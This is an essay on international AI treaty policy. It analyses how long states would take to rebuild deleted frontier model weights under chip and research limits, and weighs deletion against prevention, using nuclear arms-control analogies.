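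Suppose these restrictions lowered the rate from 6 to 2. The table shows the developer's reconstitution time for the Grok 4-sized model with and without a reduction to 5,000 chips.

| Measures in addition to the deletion | Rebuilding starts after 1 year | Rebuilding starts after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 days | 91 days |
| Research restrictions | 162 days | 108 days |
| Chip limits | 19 months | 103 days |
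| Both | about 4 years | 15 months |

Research restrictions alone hardly affect the original developer, because it has so many chips that preparation already takes up most of its retraining time. Chip limits alone work well for a year but lose nearly all their effect within three. Only the combination still passes the test after three years, with either notice period.

A treaty may not be able to achieve a rate of 2, because small experiments are very hard to police. The largest runs in the study of training data discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. *The Closing Window* adds that a state may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, and that even if it has none, its rivals can't confirm that. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less. The paper still concludes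 that governments would probably need some restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Research in states outside the agreement

The restrictions bind only members, but everyone can use what non-members publish. A state that withdraws could therefore benefit from several years of foreign improvements, even if its own laboratories had made none.

MIRI accepts that research in non-member states would reduce the size of the cluster needed for dangerous models. In the extreme case, this research could cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though MIRI expects that would take a state with little compute many years. Researchers who emigrate could speed this up, since so few people can advance the frontier. MIRI proposes denying non-members chips, banning imports of their AI services, prosecuting people who do banned research abroad, and paying former AI developers to do safer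 work at home.

How long a deletion lasts depends heavily on who stays out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. An outsider that published a model as capable as the deleted one would end the deletion's effect immediately, however strict the members' rules were.

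A small non-member with few chips can get a frontier model only through research, and the shortage of chips limits its ability to test ideas at scale. This supports MIRI's expectation of slow progress. The same reasoning doesn't apply to states that already have many chips, which is why MIRI considers it vital that they join.

### Reassessing each deletion

The parties will not know any of these rates in advance, so they need to measure them as they go. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, compared with every five for the NPT, and its drafters suspect that even three years may be too long. At a catch-up rate of 6, the required compute falls 216-fold between conferences. If the parties reviewed each deletion yearly, they would still face a sixfold fall between reviews, but they could act before most of the delay had disappeared.

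Such a review would repeat the notice-period test with current figures for the state's chips, the required compute and the best published models. The draft's technical body could supply some of the evidence, because it may test models that members train under supervision. If this year's models trained with 10²³ FLOP match last year's trained with 10²⁴, the required compute is falling about tenfold a year. When a deletion no longer passes the test, the parties could reduce the state's chips, lower a threshold, or accept that the capability has returned and monitor how people use it.

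Nobody can test a model after its deletion, so the parties should record its scores on the relevant capabilities beforehand. They should keep the test questions secret so that developers can't tune later models to them. The parties can safely keep the scores, but a large archive of the model's answers would help someone distil it.

Reviews also fail if states don't report. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit yearly declarations about their research centres and disease outbreaks. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), only 35 did so in 2003, and 98 of 185 did in 2022, the best year. A review of deletions would need figures from inspectors, because states with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer them.

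### Whether to rely on deletion at all

Barnett would rather prevent dangerous models than delete them, chiefly because nobody can yet verify that every copy is gone. Prevention is also easier to enforce, because far fewer sites can train a frontier model than can run one. The falling cost of retraining strengthens his case, because if a model was never trained, a state that withdraws from the treaty has no recipe, saved answers or engineers who know that it works, and must do the research as well as the final training run.

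But prevention requires governments to recognise the danger in time. Barnett concedes that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained, so he concludes that governments should stop early. That is sound advice for governments that already share his fears. Others will probably act only after a model has alarmed them, when it is too late to prevent that model. Their best remaining option is deletion with strict limits on chips and research, provided they also watch for surviving copies.

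Some researchers accept that capabilities will spread and want to use the delay to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown similarly argue that the developers with the most compute usually reach a new capability first, which gives governments some time to build defences before cheaper training spreads it. On this view a deletion only has to last longer than the preparations. The state with 5,000 chips would need about two years to rebuild the model at the central rate, even if it chose the best moment to start. Two years might be enough to repair the most exposed computer networks.

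Scher and colleagues object that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins. Defence also conflicts with deletion, because the model may itself be the best tool for finding the weaknesses it could exploit. A government could first use the model for defence for a few months, but this would delay the deletion and leave more copies and saved answers behind.

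Nuclear policy offers a case for keeping disarmament partly reversible. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024) notes that the United States kept a reserve of intact warheads while it cut its arsenal after the Cold War. Without that reserve, he argues, it would have reduced its deployed weapons much more slowly and might have stopped sooner. He also fears that the later decline of American weapons factories has encouraged Russia and China to build up their arsenals, because they know the United States would struggle to keep pace.

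Applied to AI, Ford's argument favours deleting models but keeping the chips, the combination that fails the notice-period test soonest. The terms that make a deletion last also make a government most reluctant to sign. *The Irreversibility Paradox* compares six arms control arrangements and finds that the more flexible ones were more resilient. This is some evidence that flexibility helps agreements survive, but the paper presents the comparison as a first attempt, and six very different cases can't show that flexibility was the cause.

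Jonathan Schell went further and proposed using the shared ability to rebuild as the deterrent. Ford calls this "weaponless deterrence" and considers it unworkable, as did the strategist Thomas Schelling. Schelling feared that states in a disarmed world would keep plans for rapid rearmament, so any serious crisis could start a race whose winner could threaten everyone else.

AI developers would face a worse version of the same problem. Schell's idea works best if all sides can rebuild equally fast, but a cluster of 700,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks, while one of 100,000 would need almost five months. As catch-up progress shortens both runs, the gap between them shrinks, and who finishes first then depends on preparation. A state that had secretly kept its data and software ready could be three months ahead of one that had not, and outsiders would find preparation much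 harder to detect than a training run.

### A moving and a frozen frontier

The value of a delay also depends on whether AI development continues elsewhere. A treaty might require the deletion of a few dangerous models while companies keep building others. A state that withdraws after three years and retrains its old model would then have a model three years out of date, while its rivals have better ones. It would do better to train a current model with the same chips. In that case, the deletion hardly affects the balance of power, whatever the reconstitution time.

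Deleting weights can still matter for capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, an equivalent model built three years later would be just as dangerous, unless defences had improved. But while the frontier keeps moving, other developers catch up quickly and probably release new open-weight models, so the delay from deletion is likely to be short.

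If a treaty freezes the frontier, the deleted model remains better than any model members are allowed to train. A state that gets it back gains a lead over everyone, so each month of delay matters far more than it would without a freeze. The delay also lasts longer, because development slows and no new teacher models appear.

Capabilities still rise slowly under a fixed cap, since developers can keep improving the models that fit under it. These models would catch up with the deleted one after nine years at a rate of 2, or after three and a half years at a rate of 6. As they get closer, a state has less to gain by leaving the treaty, but the capability the treaty was meant to withhold becomes available to all its members. Lowering the cap keeps that capability out of reach, but it also keeps the reward for withdrawing as large as it was at the start.
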